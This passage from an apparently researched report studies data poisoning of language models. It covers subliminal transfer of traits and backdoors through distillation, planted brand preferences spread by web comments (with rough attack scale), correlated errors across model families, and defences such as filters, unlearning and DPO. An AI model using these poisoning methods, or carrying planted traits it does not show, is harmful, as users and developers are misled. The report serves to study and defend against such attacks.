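Draganov and colleagues found that the strength of the transfer depended on the teacher's examples as a share of the training set, rather than on their number. A set with 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples produced as strong a transfer as one with 4,000 and 6,000, since both were 40% poisoned. This is the opposite of the 250-document result for backdoors, and it suggests that a few such examples would have little effect in a large, mixed corpus. Dilution doesn't protect a developer who takes all of a student's training data from one teacher, because the share is then 100%.

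However, adding clean data can strengthen the effect of poisoned data. *Homeopathic Learning* reports this for a planted persona, and it also occurs with traits that pass through number lists, even when the poisoned examples have no visible effect on their own. The result was a backdoor that appeared only with a particular trigger, and the effect disappeared when the researchers removed the trigger from the poisoned examples. A planted belief has no trigger, so this finding may not apply to it, but developers still cannot assume that dilution makes poisoned data harmless.

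### The dispute over low-rank fine-tuning

Many of these experiments used a cheaper form of fine-tuning called low-rank adaptation (LoRA). It leaves each of the model's original weight matrices $W_0$ unchanged and trains a small addition to it:

$$W=W_0+\frac{\alpha}{r}BA.$$

$B$ and $A$ are narrow matrices, $\alpha$ scales the change, and the rank $r$ limits how many independent directions the change can have. Full fine-tuning changes all the weights without this limit.

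Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is an artifact of LoRA. The effect was weak at very low ranks, rose to a peak, fell again at high ranks and disappeared with full fine-tuning. Qwen2.5-7B named the wolf in 8.9% of answers before training, and in 1.0% at rank 2, 50.4% at rank 32 and 22.0% at rank 256 after training. A student can match the teacher's numbers either by learning the pattern of digits directly or by adopting the preference that goes with it. Nief and colleagues believe that certain ranks favour adopting the preference.

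They also found that the effect depends on context. At rank 32, the 50.4% fell to 12.9% when they left out the system prompt used in training. Switching off the trained addition only at the word "Qwen" in that prompt removed or greatly weakened the effect.

Blank and colleagues likewise found no transfer with full fine-tuning in three models, but they attribute this to a signal too weak for the preference to appear. In their experiments, students could also learn a steering vector under full fine-tuning, but more weakly and less consistently. The effect also needed an adaptive optimiser, which adjusts the step size separately for each parameter. With plain gradient descent, a few parameters with very large gradients masked the signal.

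Later work contradicts both of these limits. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) found transfer in base models with full fine-tuning and plain gradient descent. Training on artificial lists that matched only the teacher's number frequencies, with the numbers in random order, preserved much of the effect in Pythia models and less of it in OLMo models. The LessWrong post *Subliminal learning happens at every rank* argues that the effect can also appear at higher ranks but needs much more data. Transfer grew with rank when preference pairs were selected by Aden-Ali and colleagues' method.

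The effect therefore seems to be more than an artifact of LoRA, though LoRA clearly makes it easier to produce in many settings. It is still uncertain how much commercial developers should worry. Gisler and colleagues and Draganov and colleagues trained OpenAI's models through the company's fine-tuning service, and OpenAI does not disclose the method it uses. The clearest evidence from full fine-tuning concerns preferences for animals, trees and colours in base models.

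### Ten generations of students

Vo and colleagues tested how long a trait lasts in a lineage, a chain of models each trained on the previous model's outputs. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on 90 examples expressing a preference for owls, then had it continue 30,000 lists of numbers. A fresh copy of the original model trained on the lists that passed a filter allowing only digits and punctuation, then wrote lists for the next copy. They ran three lineages for ten generations.

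| Model | Answers naming an owl | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0 of 300 | 0% |
| Three teachers | 180 of 180 | 100% |
| First generation | 100 of 180 | 55.6% |
| Tenth generation | 38 of 180 | 21.1% |

The first step cost the most, and it was also the only one that changed the kind of training data from text about owls to numbers. Over the next nine steps, the average share that remained from one generation to the next was

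$$\left(\frac{21.1}{55.6}\right)^{1/9}\approx 0.90.$$

The decline slowed in the later generations. Ten generations are too few to tell whether the preference would disappear or settle at a low level.

The researchers chose two of the three seeds because a high share of those teachers' output had passed the filter. Eight teachers trained in the same way all named owls in every test, but the share of their lists that passed ranged from 1.5% to 96.5%. The filter rejected nearly all the lists from two of them because they wrote mostly text instead of numbers. In a chain that started from such a teacher, the trait did not pass to the students. The published rates therefore describe three favourable chains and are probably higher than the average for randomly chosen teachers.

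Vo and colleagues also looked for the trait in the students' activations, by measuring how far these had moved from the original model's in the direction that training had moved the teachers'. To keep the test independent, they took this direction from the teachers of the other two lineages. By the tenth generation, the students' activations at one of the later layers had still moved about 57% as far as the teachers', although the students named owls only 21.1% of the time.

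When the researchers removed the default system prompt, the tenth-generation students never named owls in 180 answers. The internal measure was still positive for every question, at 26–29% of the teachers' level, while it was essentially zero in a control lineage without the trait. The researchers then added the average difference between each student's activations and the original model's to the original model. At the strongest setting and without a system prompt, this made the original model name owls in 18.9% of answers on average across the three lineages, and in 35% for one of them. The students had evidently kept something that could produce the preference but did not express it without the system prompt.

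Testing only the visible answers could therefore miss an inherited trait, just as it could miss a planted claim that post-training had suppressed. But the internal measure requires copies of the teachers, and Vo and colleagues already knew what to look for. Every generation also restarted from the same base model, as the theorem requires. A chain of models from different developers would rarely meet that condition.

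### What this means for planted facts

The table shows what each study transferred. None of the traits was a false claim about the world.

| Study | What the student acquired | Kind of trait | Transfer to a different base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud and colleagues | Love of an animal, misaligned behaviour | Preference, disposition | Mostly failed |
| Gisler and colleagues | Love of dolphins or eagles | Preference | Not tested |
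| Draganov and colleagues | Favourable view of a person, religion or country | Preference | Worked |
| *Subliminal Effects in Your Data* | Answering in a particular language | Disposition | Worked |
| Nief and colleagues | Love of an animal, tree or band | Preference | Not tested |
| Blank and colleagues | Love of an animal | Preference | Failure predicted from the mechanism |
| Dubiński and colleagues | An arbitrary numerical rule, better letter counting | Skill | Failed for letter counting |
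| Dubiński and colleagues | French after a female name | Backdoor | Not tested |
| Dubiński and colleagues | Cheating at chess | Disposition | Not tested |
| Vo and colleagues | Love of owls over ten generations | Preference | Not tested |

Transfer through unrelated data, such as number lists, mostly fails when teacher and student come from different base models. This greatly limits how much such data could spread a belief planted in pretraining, because a student that shares the teacher's poisoned base already has the belief before distillation starts. Such transfer also mostly fails when a developer uses an old model to write pretraining text for a new one, because the new model starts from random parameters.

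The remaining case is a belief planted after two models have split from a clean base. For example, someone might train an open model on poisoned text, then use it to write training data for another copy of the original. If the false claim behaved like the arbitrary rule, it would transfer more easily through the first model's output probabilities than through the text it wrote.

Transfer between model families is a more plausible risk for commercial preferences than for facts, because a liking for HP printers is more like a favourable view of Reagan than like a wrong figure for the area of Texas. But the teachers in *Phantom Transfer* had instructions to favour their subject, while the brand preference in Graf and colleagues' largest model had shrunk to a few points after SFT. Vo and colleagues note that in Blank and colleagues' experiments, students of fine-tuned teachers expressed the trait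 less than students of prompted teachers. A preference left over from pretraining may therefore be too weak to transfer through answers about other subjects.

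## When several models share the same planted belief

If assistants from five companies all learned to prefer HP printers to Epson from the same attacker's text, their agreement amounts to a single opinion. Users and developers often treat agreement between models as a sign that an answer is correct, but comparing these assistants with each other will not reveal the planted preference.

### How one planted claim can reach several models

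Models from different developers can share a web crawl, a published synthetic dataset, a teacher or a set of open weights.

Any developer can download Common Crawl, the main source of Olmo 3's pretraining text. Each developer filters it differently, but an attacker does not need the same comment to pass every filter. If a second developer's filters were as strict as Olmo 3's, the roughly 6,300 posted comments needed to place 250 documents in Olmo 3's corpus would also place about 250 in the second, though not the same 250. The attacker could therefore reach both models without posting more comments. But each model's post-training would weaken the claim separately.

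Models can also come to share a planted claim through published post-training data. Graf and colleagues trained their models on part of Dolci, Olmo 3's post-training collection, so an error in that part could have reached both their models and Olmo 3. General question-and-answer data is a weak route for ordinary poison, because Liang and colleagues found that a poisoned model rarely repeats it in such answers. Rewritten web pages are a stronger route, since most planted preferences survive rewriting.

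Any other model trained, like Olmo 3, on answers from QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1 could pick up the same errors from these shared teachers.

Models are most closely linked when one is built on another's open weights, because the second starts with everything the first learned. Meta appears to have built its Llama 3.2 90B vision model on the text-only Llama 3.1 70B. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) report in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* that when both models answered a multiple-choice question wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 97% of the time. The figure was 99.87% for Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3. The researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between those two models, and an outsider can't always tell which models share a component.

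### How often models make the same mistake

Models also share many errors that nobody planted. Kim and colleagues measured this on two public leaderboards by checking how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

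Random guessing is a weak baseline for agreement on errors, because some wrong options are more tempting than others to anyone who doesn't know the answer. Shared components explain part of the agreement above that baseline. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, agreement was 6.6 percentage points higher for models from the same company and 7.6 points higher for models with the same base architecture. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even when they came from different companies.

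Specialised subjects can produce even more agreement. On questions about Colombian law, models that answered wrongly picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, according to *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026). A majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (2026) examined names that models made up while writing Rust code. It found that 55% of the invented module names appeared in more than one model's output, compared with 25% of other invented names. The researchers suggest that gaps in the pretraining data cause this overlap, so models can share an error because the same information was missing from their training data.

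Two accurate models will agree often simply because both are right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for this with

$$\kappa=\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}},$$

where $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the observed agreement and $c_{\text{exp}}$ the agreement expected from two independent models with the same accuracies. Two models that are each right on 90% of four-option questions should agree on about 81.3% by chance. If they actually agree on 90%, then $\kappa$ is about 0.46. The published version uses the models' probabilities for each option instead of only their final choices. Across 130 models, similarity rose with capability, even though Goel and colleagues compared each model only with models from other developers.

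### Shared errors and hard questions

Two models can fail on the same questions just because those questions are hard. Goel and colleagues found only slightly more similarity on harder questions and concluded that difficulty was not a significant explanation for the trend. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reached a different result when they reanalysed the leaderboard data. They estimated an ability $\theta_j$ for each model $j$, and an easiness $d_i$ and a sensitivity to ability $a_i$ for each item $i$, so that

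$$P(\text{model } j \text{ is correct on item } i)=\Phi(a_i\theta_j+d_i),$$

where $\Phi$ turns any number into a probability. They then looked for correlation in the errors that this formula did not predict. Most of the apparent correlation disappeared, and some of it became slightly negative.

But the formula estimates how hard each question is from the models' own mistakes. When Jo and colleagues included only OpenAI models, those models looked almost unrelated, and their correlation appeared only after they added models from other companies. A planted belief would cause the same problem. If every model in a study had been trained to believe that California is larger than Texas, the analysis would treat the comparison as a hard question and would not flag the shared answer as unusual.

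Disagreement among people answering a question provides a measure of its difficulty that does not depend on the models. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families classify how pairs of sentences relate, using questions with 100 human answers each. The models' majority votes were 22 percentage points less accurate than they would have been if the models' errors were independent. Human disagreement explained only 6.8% of that shortfall, or 13.5% with a finer division of the questions. The rest is not necessarily due to shared training data, because models may find different questions hard than people do.

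### Whether different model families help

For two models to accept the same false claim, they must both be wrong about it. If $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the shares of false claims that each accepts and $\rho$ is the correlation between their errors, then

$$P(\text{both accept})=p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) used probes on the activations of 15 open models to measure how strongly acceptance of false claims correlates between models. The correlation was 0.36 for pairs within a model family and 0.26 for pairs across families. If each model accepted 10% of false claims, both models in a pair would accept 4.2% of them at the higher correlation and 3.3% at the lower one. In the actual measurements, pairing models from different families reduced shared acceptance of false claims only from 9.8% to 8.9%.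 With another type of probe, the correlation also fell, but shared acceptance rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

The same study introduces a way to find some shared errors without knowing the truth. If two models each accept both "Texas is larger than California" and the reverse, they must both be wrong about one of them. This check misses a consistently learned belief, because a model with the planted claim would accept only the false statement.

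Studies disagree on how much model family affects shared errors. In *SynthAVE* (2026), where models judged product descriptions, errors correlated at 0.53 within families and 0.34 across them. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found no clear family difference in rough numerical estimates. Equally accurate models can in principle differ, but *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) notes that standard training often doesn't produce such differences unless developers aim for them.

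### Similar answers without a right answer

A planted brand preference would show up in answers to open-ended requests, such as recommendations and product descriptions. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) compared 25 models on 100 open-ended requests. The average similarity in meaning between two models' answers, as measured by software, ranged from 71% to 82%. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o used some of the same phrases when asked to describe a line of iPhone cases. Jiang and colleagues suggest shared data pipelines or contamination with synthetic data as possible causes, but could not test either because developers keep the details of their training private.

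Part of this similarity comes from answering the same request. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, found that answers to the same request typically scored 0.70–0.72 even when they expressed different ideas. Jiang and colleagues had used answers to unrelated requests as their reference, which typically score about 0.11. Some excess similarity remained, as their pairs of answers scored above 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas. Neither study included people's answers to the same requests, so neither can show how much of the excess is specific to language models.

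### The effective number of votes

Correlated errors reduce the value of asking more models. Suppose $n$ models have errors of equal size $\sigma$, and every pair of errors has correlation $r$. The variance of their average error is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\left[1+(n-1)r\right].$$

An average of $m$ independent errors has variance $\sigma^2/m$. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent models that would be equally informative:

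$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}.$$

For five models with an error correlation of 0.6, this is $5/3.4\approx1.5$. Adding more models can't raise it above $1/r$, which is about 1.7 here. The table applies the formula to three measured correlations.

| Study | Task | Answers combined | Correlation | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | Classifying pairs of sentences | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
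| *SynthAVE* | Judging product descriptions | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| *Shared Item-Level Error* | Rough numerical estimates | 30 | 0.59 | 1.7 |

The formula assumes that all pairs are equally correlated. Kohli checked the result with a method that does not need this assumption and got almost the same answer. The $r$ in the formula is different from the 60% that Kim and colleagues report, which is how often two models agree when both are wrong.

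Correlated errors are sometimes weak evidence of shared knowledge. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. Each error is the predicted probability minus the outcome, which is 0 or 1. Two forecasters who answered 50% every time would therefore have perfectly correlated errors, because the same outcome is subtracted from both forecasts.

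A panel with a small effective number can still be useful. In *SynthAVE*, the panel outperformed every individual judge, although Kohli's panel did not clearly beat its best member on any dataset. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) finds that consensus between models can be a good check on reasoning, depending mainly on how independent their errors are. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) found that confident errors recurred across providers, and likewise treats consistency as evidence of correctness only under some conditions.

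### What an average correlation misses

A planted belief might affect every model's answer to one question but not their answers to thousands of others. It would barely change the average correlation between models, but a vote among them on that question would be worthless.

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves that correlations between pairs of models cannot determine how often a whole group fails together. All 67 tested models, from 21 providers, failed on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%, while a statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted 2.3%. With only 17 such problems, the true rate could be from 3% to 8%. These problems counted as joint failures even if the models gave different wrong answers, so the result concerns joint failure more than shared beliefs. Still, it suggests that some problems have a feature that makes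 every model fail, and a planted claim could have a similar effect.

### How a common source changes the evidence

Bayes' theorem shows how much five models' agreement should change a reader's mind. Suppose each model gives the right verdict on a claim 90% of the time, whether the claim is true or false. If their errors are independent, the probability that all five endorse the claim is higher for a true claim than for a false one by a factor of

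$$\left(\frac{0.9}{0.1}\right)^5=59{,}049.$$

Now suppose there is a probability $c$ that a common source makes all five endorse the claim regardless of whether it is true. The factor becomes

$$\frac{c+(1-c)\,0.9^5}{c+(1-c)\,0.1^5}.$$

With $c$ at 5%, this is $0.611/0.0500\approx12$. A reader who started with even odds should be about 92% confident in the claim, compared with 99.998% if the models were independent. A reader who started at 5% confidence should reach 39%.

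The table gives the factor for other values of $c$ and other numbers of models, all of which endorse the claim.

| Chance of a common source | One model | Three models | Five models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9 | 729 | 59,049 |
| 0.1% | 8.9 | 365 | 585 |
| 1% | 8.3 | 67 | 59 |
| 5% | 6.2 | 15 | 12 |
| 20% | 3.3 | 3.9 | 3.4 |

If there is a 5% chance that the models share a planted belief, agreement among five models is slightly weaker evidence for a claim than agreement among three. Independent models with a 10% error rate would sometimes disagree even about a true claim, so a common source becomes more likely as the number of models that all agree grows. Agreement among ten models raises the odds that the claim is true by a factor of about 8.

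The 5% is an illustration, because nobody has measured how often claims have a common planted source. The calculation also assumes that such a source is equally likely for true and false claims. Attackers have less reason to plant true claims, but even if they planted only false ones, the factor would still be about 12.

The assumption that the source controls all five models matters much more. If post-training weakens the belief so that each model independently has a 50% chance of following the source, the factor rises from 12 to about 237. Evidence on how well beliefs survive post-training therefore affects how far users can trust agreement between models.

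In the original example, the effective number of votes would understate the risk that all five models endorse a false claim. On false claims, a 5% chance of a common source produces a pairwise correlation of about 0.31, so the five models count as 2.2 independent ones. With the same individual error rate, 2.2 independent models would all endorse a false claim about 1.3% of the time, but the five models with the common source would do so 5% of the time.

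Ordinary shared errors can make agreement between models weaker evidence, just as much as a shared planted belief can. The nine models in Kohli's paper all gave the same answer to 319 questions, and that answer was right on 290 of them, or about 91%. If the models' errors had been independent, their unanimous answers should have been right 99.99% of the time.

### "Vegetative electron microscopy"

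"Vegetative electron microscopy" is a shared error that nobody seems to have planted. The phrase is meaningless but has appeared in several scientific papers. According to Retraction Watch's *As a nonsense phrase of shady provenance makes the rounds*, it may come from the faulty digitisation of a 1959 article in which "vegetative" was printed next to "electron microscopy" in the adjacent column.

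OpenAI's models and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 have both produced the erroneous phrase "vegetative electron microscopy". Freethink's *AI thinks “vegetative electron microscopy” is real — it’s not* suggests that the companies trained on the same freely accessible data. If so, the error would be in the models' weights. Live search is a less likely source, because searching for the phrase also finds articles that explain the mistake.

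Nobody outside the companies can confirm this. An article from the ADM+S Centre, an Australian research centre, says that OpenAI and many other developers will not give precise details of their training data. The case is good but indirect evidence that one error on the web can reach the weights of separately developed models. It also involves an unusual term with few competing statements, unlike a claim about the size of Texas.

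### The Pravda network

The Pravda network is a group of websites that republish pro-Russian material from state media and other sources. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) was first to report that NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, had audited the network's influence on ten chatbots. The chatbots repeated the network's claims in 33% of their responses, and all ten did so at least once. The campaign was deliberate, and the American Sunlight Project, a nonprofit, had already concluded that its main purpose was probably to influence AI systems.

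Most of the evidence suggests that the shared error comes from live search. BGNES's *Russian misinformation infects AI chatbots* reports that seven of the ten chatbots cited specific Pravda articles as sources. Meduza (2025) quotes NewsGuard describing the network as infiltrating chatbots' "retrieved data". A chatbot can repeat such an article within hours of publication without any change to its weights. Chatbots that find the same page share its error, but the error may disappear when the page drops out of the search results.

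The 33% figure does not show how much of the material, if any, had entered the weights. Asking the same models with search switched off would help separate what they learned in training from what they found through search. The date of a claim would also help, because a model cannot have learned about an event from training data that predates it.

The Pravda network could still reach later models through training. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found the network's websites cited in Wikipedia articles and in notes that X users added to posts. Wikipedia is part of many training corpora, but a citation in a footnote does not necessarily put the false claim into the article's text.

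### The invented disease

A smaller case, closer to a controlled experiment, began in early 2024, when a team led by the Swedish researcher Almira Osmanovic Thunström invented a disease called bixonimania and published two blog posts and two scientific preprints about it. Smithsonian Magazine reports that the name of the preprints' first author translates as "lying loser". Futurism reports that the papers referred to "Star Trek" and "The Simpsons" to make the hoax obvious.

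Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini and the search engine Perplexity treated a deliberately invented disease as real. ChatGPT first described it as probably made up, then as real a few days later.

These answers don't show that the models learned the claim in training. Four documents are far fewer than the 2,000 to 10,000 that Slocum and colleagues usually needed to plant a false fact by fine-tuning. An invented disease should need fewer because no other text competes with the claim, and later pages may have repeated it. But a search for such a rare word would find the original documents, so retrieval is the simpler explanation. Retrieval could also explain why ChatGPT changed its answer, although a model can give different answers to the same question without search.

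### Experiments with one poison in several model families

Researchers have planted the same preference in separately pretrained models, but only through fine-tuning. Draganov and colleagues trained GPT-4.1, Gemma 3 and OLMo 2 on answers from the same teacher, and the model acquired the teacher's preference in nearly all combinations of model and subject. The data did not have to pass a developer's web filters, nor did the preference have to survive later post-training.

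Models trained on the same data did not all develop equally strong preferences. In additional tests, after training on pro-Catholic answers, Gemma 4 12B named Catholicism as its favourite 38% of the time, Llama 3.1 8B 40% and Qwen3 14B 12%, although Qwen had the highest rate of the three for Reagan. A panel of these models would therefore still disagree in many cases, so assuming that a common source controls every model is too pessimistic here.

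The models agreed more closely in Chaudhari and colleagues' experiment, where the teacher's answers openly advertised the invented company Gibble. Two students of the same teacher, from different model families, each repeated the advertisement in more than 95% of their review summaries. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* found that transfer through unrelated data is much weaker between separately trained models than within one model.

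As of early December 2026, no published experiment appears to have planted one belief in a shared web crawl and then found it in separately developed model families after post-training. Such an experiment would need at least two families with different data filters and post-training, along with clean versions of each. The shared effect of the poison would be

$$P(\text{both favour the claim}\mid\text{poisoned})-P(\text{both favour the claim}\mid\text{clean}).$$

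A shared planted belief could be hard to detect. If SFT left each model with an effect as small as the 2.6 points in Graf and colleagues' largest model, and the models' answers were otherwise independent, the joint rate would rise by less than 3 points. Distinguishing that increase from chance would take about 2,000 test questions, compared with the 60 in their study.

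## Measures that weaken a planted belief, and what they achieved

Ordinary SFT, though not designed as a defence, produced the largest measured reduction in a brand preference planted during pretraining. In an experiment by Graf and colleagues, it removed 60–96% of the effect at the highest poison rate. Researchers have proposed other measures that would act before training, and have tested some on models that already hold the planted content. Nearly all of those tests used content planted during fine-tuning or further training, so the results may not hold for a belief learned from a web page during pretraining.

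### Keeping planted text out of the corpus

Graf and colleagues propose three changes to how developers process web pages, none of which they tested:

- remove reader comments before converting a page to plain text, or apply separate filters to them
- flag pages that accept posts from people without an account, or give them less weight
- compare snapshots of a page from successive crawls and flag those where new reader-submitted text has appeared

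Existing filters evaluate whole documents and barely distinguish planted comments from natural ones. Among comments that remained after conversion to plain text, 5.5% of planted ones and 7.2% of natural ones passed the filters.

Removing comments would close this route completely if the software recognised every comment. If it missed one in ten, an attacker would need about 63,000 posts instead of 6,300 to place 250 documents, but a bot could still post that many. Reducing the poison rate tenfold may also do little to weaken the belief, since the effect in Graf and colleagues' largest base model was almost as strong at 0.01% as at 0.1%. Removing all comments would also discard useful discussion, such as the Reddit threads that Olmo 3's developers deliberately included.

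Comparing snapshots fails when the attacker comments on a page before its first crawl. It might work better against false Wikipedia edits, because editors usually revert them before the next snapshot.

Website owners can also require accounts, limit how fast people post and moderate comments. WordPress runs 85.2% of the pages where Graf and colleagues detected comments, so a change to its default settings could affect most of those pages.

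### Training on the truth, editing and unlearning

Tian and Rizoiu tested the most direct remedy, training on true statements about the planted subject. This corrected the models' direct answers, but its effect on the guessing game depended on how the researchers had planted the false capitals.

In one version, false statements replaced the true ones in the training text. After correction, these models scored below chance in the game. As a control, the researchers gave copies of the models the same amount of training on unrelated text. Compared with this control, correction lowered game accuracy by 27–72 percentage points more in the poisoned models than in clean ones.

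In the other version, the false statements appeared alongside the true ones, and the damage was much smaller. The corrected models preferred the true capital in 98.8% of comparisons. Their game accuracy was 82.7%, down from 88.8% before correction. In some runs it was higher than that of clean models given the same correction, and in others it was lower. This version is closer to web poisoning, because an attacker can add pages but cannot delete the accurate ones. Both results come from one model with three runs per condition.

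Narrow training can also reduce general ability. In a separate experiment, training a 9-billion-parameter model on true statements about capitals lowered its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by about 4 points, and training it on true statements about the spleen lowered the score by about 8. A developer correcting many facts this way would probably need to mix in general text.

Knowledge editing may only partly correct a planted belief. Models edited with AlphaEdit, one such method, often learned only one consequence of a planted fact, so an edit that restored the true area of Texas might correct the direct answer but not a calculation that uses the area. Slocum and colleagues did not test editing as a remedy.

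Unlearning tries to reverse the training on particular examples. *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026) applies it to models with poisoned summarisation behaviour. The method looks for fine-tuning examples with an unusually strong influence on the model, checks how they affect its behaviour, and then takes training steps in the opposite direction:

$$\theta_{\text{new}}=\theta+\eta\,\nabla L_{\text{poison}}(\theta).$$

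Ordinary training subtracts this gradient to reduce the loss $L$. Adding it instead makes the model less likely to reproduce the poisoned answers. This step requires the fine-tuning data. Without that data, one can look for signs of poisoning in the finished model but not remove the poison this way. The method also seems poorly suited to web poisoning, because one comment among trillions of tokens is unlikely to have a noticeable influence.

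### Further fine-tuning and DPO

Developers often train reasoning models on public collections of questions with worked solutions. In *Thought-Transfer*, Chaudhari, Rathbun and colleagues (2026) altered the reasoning in 1% of such examples without changing the questions or the correct final answers. Ten altered chemistry examples out of 1,000 taught a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model to recommend an invented textbook in 79% of its answers about study materials.

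With the same number of examples, 43% of the relevant answers reflected the false belief that aromaticity, a property that stabilises certain ring-shaped molecules, occurs only in molecules like benzene. The researchers suggest that this rate was lower because the claim competed with what the model had learned in pretraining.

They then tested whether later training removed a planted behaviour, apparently the textbook recommendation. The table also gives scores on GPQA, a graduate-level science test, and MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems.

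| Model | Later training | Planted behaviour | GPQA | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14B | None | 81% | 50.5% | 86.0% |
| 14B | Clean examples | 80% | 48.5% | 85.8% |
| 14B | Clean examples and the original poisoned set | 83% | 52.0% | 86.6% |
| 3B | None | 60% | 32.0% | 63.8% |
| 3B | DPO, one pass | 56% | 31.3% | 61.8% |
| 3B | DPO, two passes | 51% | 30.3% | 51.2% |

Two passes of DPO reduced the planted behaviour by 9 points and the mathematics score by 12.6 points. The 9-point drop is not much larger than its standard error, which is about 7 points with 100 test questions per model if the two sets of answers are treated as independent. The 10,000 preference pairs compared correct and incorrect mathematical reasoning and did not involve textbooks. DPO on pairs about recommendations might work better, but the developer would first have to suspect a planted recommendation.

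Longer reasoning did not reliably help either. Raising the reasoning limit from 512 to 2,048 tokens reduced false answers about aromaticity by 12%, but the error returned at 4,096 tokens and above. The textbook recommendation rate stayed near 80% at every limit.

### Filtering training examples

A developer can screen examples from a contractor, a public dataset or a teacher model before training on them. Perplexity filters remove text that a model predicts poorly, on the assumption that poisoned text reads unnaturally. But in the distillation study by Chaudhari and colleagues, the planted advertisements had an average perplexity of 7.8, compared with 14.1 for ordinary answers, so a filter that removed the least predictable answers would mostly have removed clean ones.

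Standard bias detectors also failed, because they are designed to detect insults and hostility. They found no toxic language in answers with or without the advertisement. One detector rated 61.4% of the clean product summaries as negative, but only 32.9% of those with the advertisement. A model prompted to score answers for general bias gave similar scores to answers with and without the advertisement.

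Liang and colleagues built a detector for poison inserted into an otherwise normal answer. It averages perplexity over a short window of tokens and flags sudden changes. The table compares its results with those from *Thought-Transfer*. "Disguised" means the researchers chose the insertion point carefully and had a model write linking text around the poison.

| Filter | Planted content | Poison caught | Clean examples removed |
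|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity limit | Altered reasoning | 15% | 18% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro as grader, strict limit | Altered reasoning | 4% | 2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro as grader, looser limit | Appended to the reasoning | 41% | 14% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro as grader, looser limit | Merged into the reasoning | 18% | 14% |
| Sudden-change detector, 3 tokens | Inserted at random | 87.2% | 13.6% |
| Sudden-change detector, 3 tokens | Disguised | 29.2% | 13.6% |
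| Sudden-change detector, 7 tokens | Inserted at random | 40.8% | 4.8% |
| Sudden-change detector, 7 tokens | Disguised | 11.6% | 4.8% |

Liang and colleagues report that 86.5% of the examples flagged in the fifth row were poisoned, but their test set contained equal numbers of clean and poisoned examples. At the 2% poison rate they used for training, the share would be

$$\frac{0.02\times0.872}{0.02\times0.872+0.98\times0.136}\approx 12\%.$$

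For disguised poison, it would be about 4%. The looser grader has a similar problem. If it were applied to 1,000 examples, ten of them with merged poison, it would remove about 139 clean examples and two poisoned ones, lowering the poisoned share only from 1% to about 0.95%.

Draganov and colleagues tested 11 defences against preferences hidden in ordinary answers. These included filters based on word frequencies and numerical representations of the text, a classifier trained on known poison, and a model grader given the target and method of attack. They also had another model paraphrase every answer. None of the defences stopped the attack consistently, although the model grader and the word-frequency filter stopped more conventional poisons. The classifier picked the correct category out of five about 30% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

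### Changing the teacher or the student's training

Using several teachers reduces the share of the student's training answers that contain a claim made by only one of them. Suppose a developer divides the questions equally among three teachers, and one of them states a false claim in 90% of its relevant answers. The student then sees the claim in 30% of all relevant answers. If it learns that frequency and always gives the most likely answer, it will answer correctly. This calculation assumes that the other two teachers do not share the belief.

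Developers can also combine models at inference time. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* describes a 2026 method by Narang and colleagues that uses agreement among models trained on different datasets to suppress a trait that only a minority of the datasets carry, though the individual models still learn it.

Using a teacher whose base model differs from the student's reduces transfer through number lists, but it does not stop the student from learning claims that are visible in the training data, such as the advertisements in Chaudhari and colleagues' distillation study.

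Liu and colleagues kept the same teacher and changed the student's training. They measured how far the student had moved towards a known trait, written here as $c$, and penalised movement outside a permitted range:

$$L=L_{\text{SFT}}+\lambda\left[\max(0,c-\tau_{\text{high}})^2+\max(0,\tau_{\text{low}}-c)^2\right].$$

The penalty is zero between $\tau_{\text{low}}$ and $\tau_{\text{high}}$, and $\lambda$ sets its strength outside that range. In one test with a misaligned teacher, the penalty cut the share of misaligned answers from 29.55% to 6.45% with little loss of accuracy on the main task. However, the developer must already know the trait to define $c$.

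*Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, from October 2026, removes that requirement. Its method, STIFLE, has the teacher write datasets for several unrelated tasks and trains a separate copy of the same base model on each. A trait should change every copy's weights by about the same amount, while the skills for each task should change them by different amounts. The method estimates the trait's direction as

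$$\hat u=\frac{S^{-1}\bar\Delta}{\lVert S^{-1}\bar\Delta\rVert},$$

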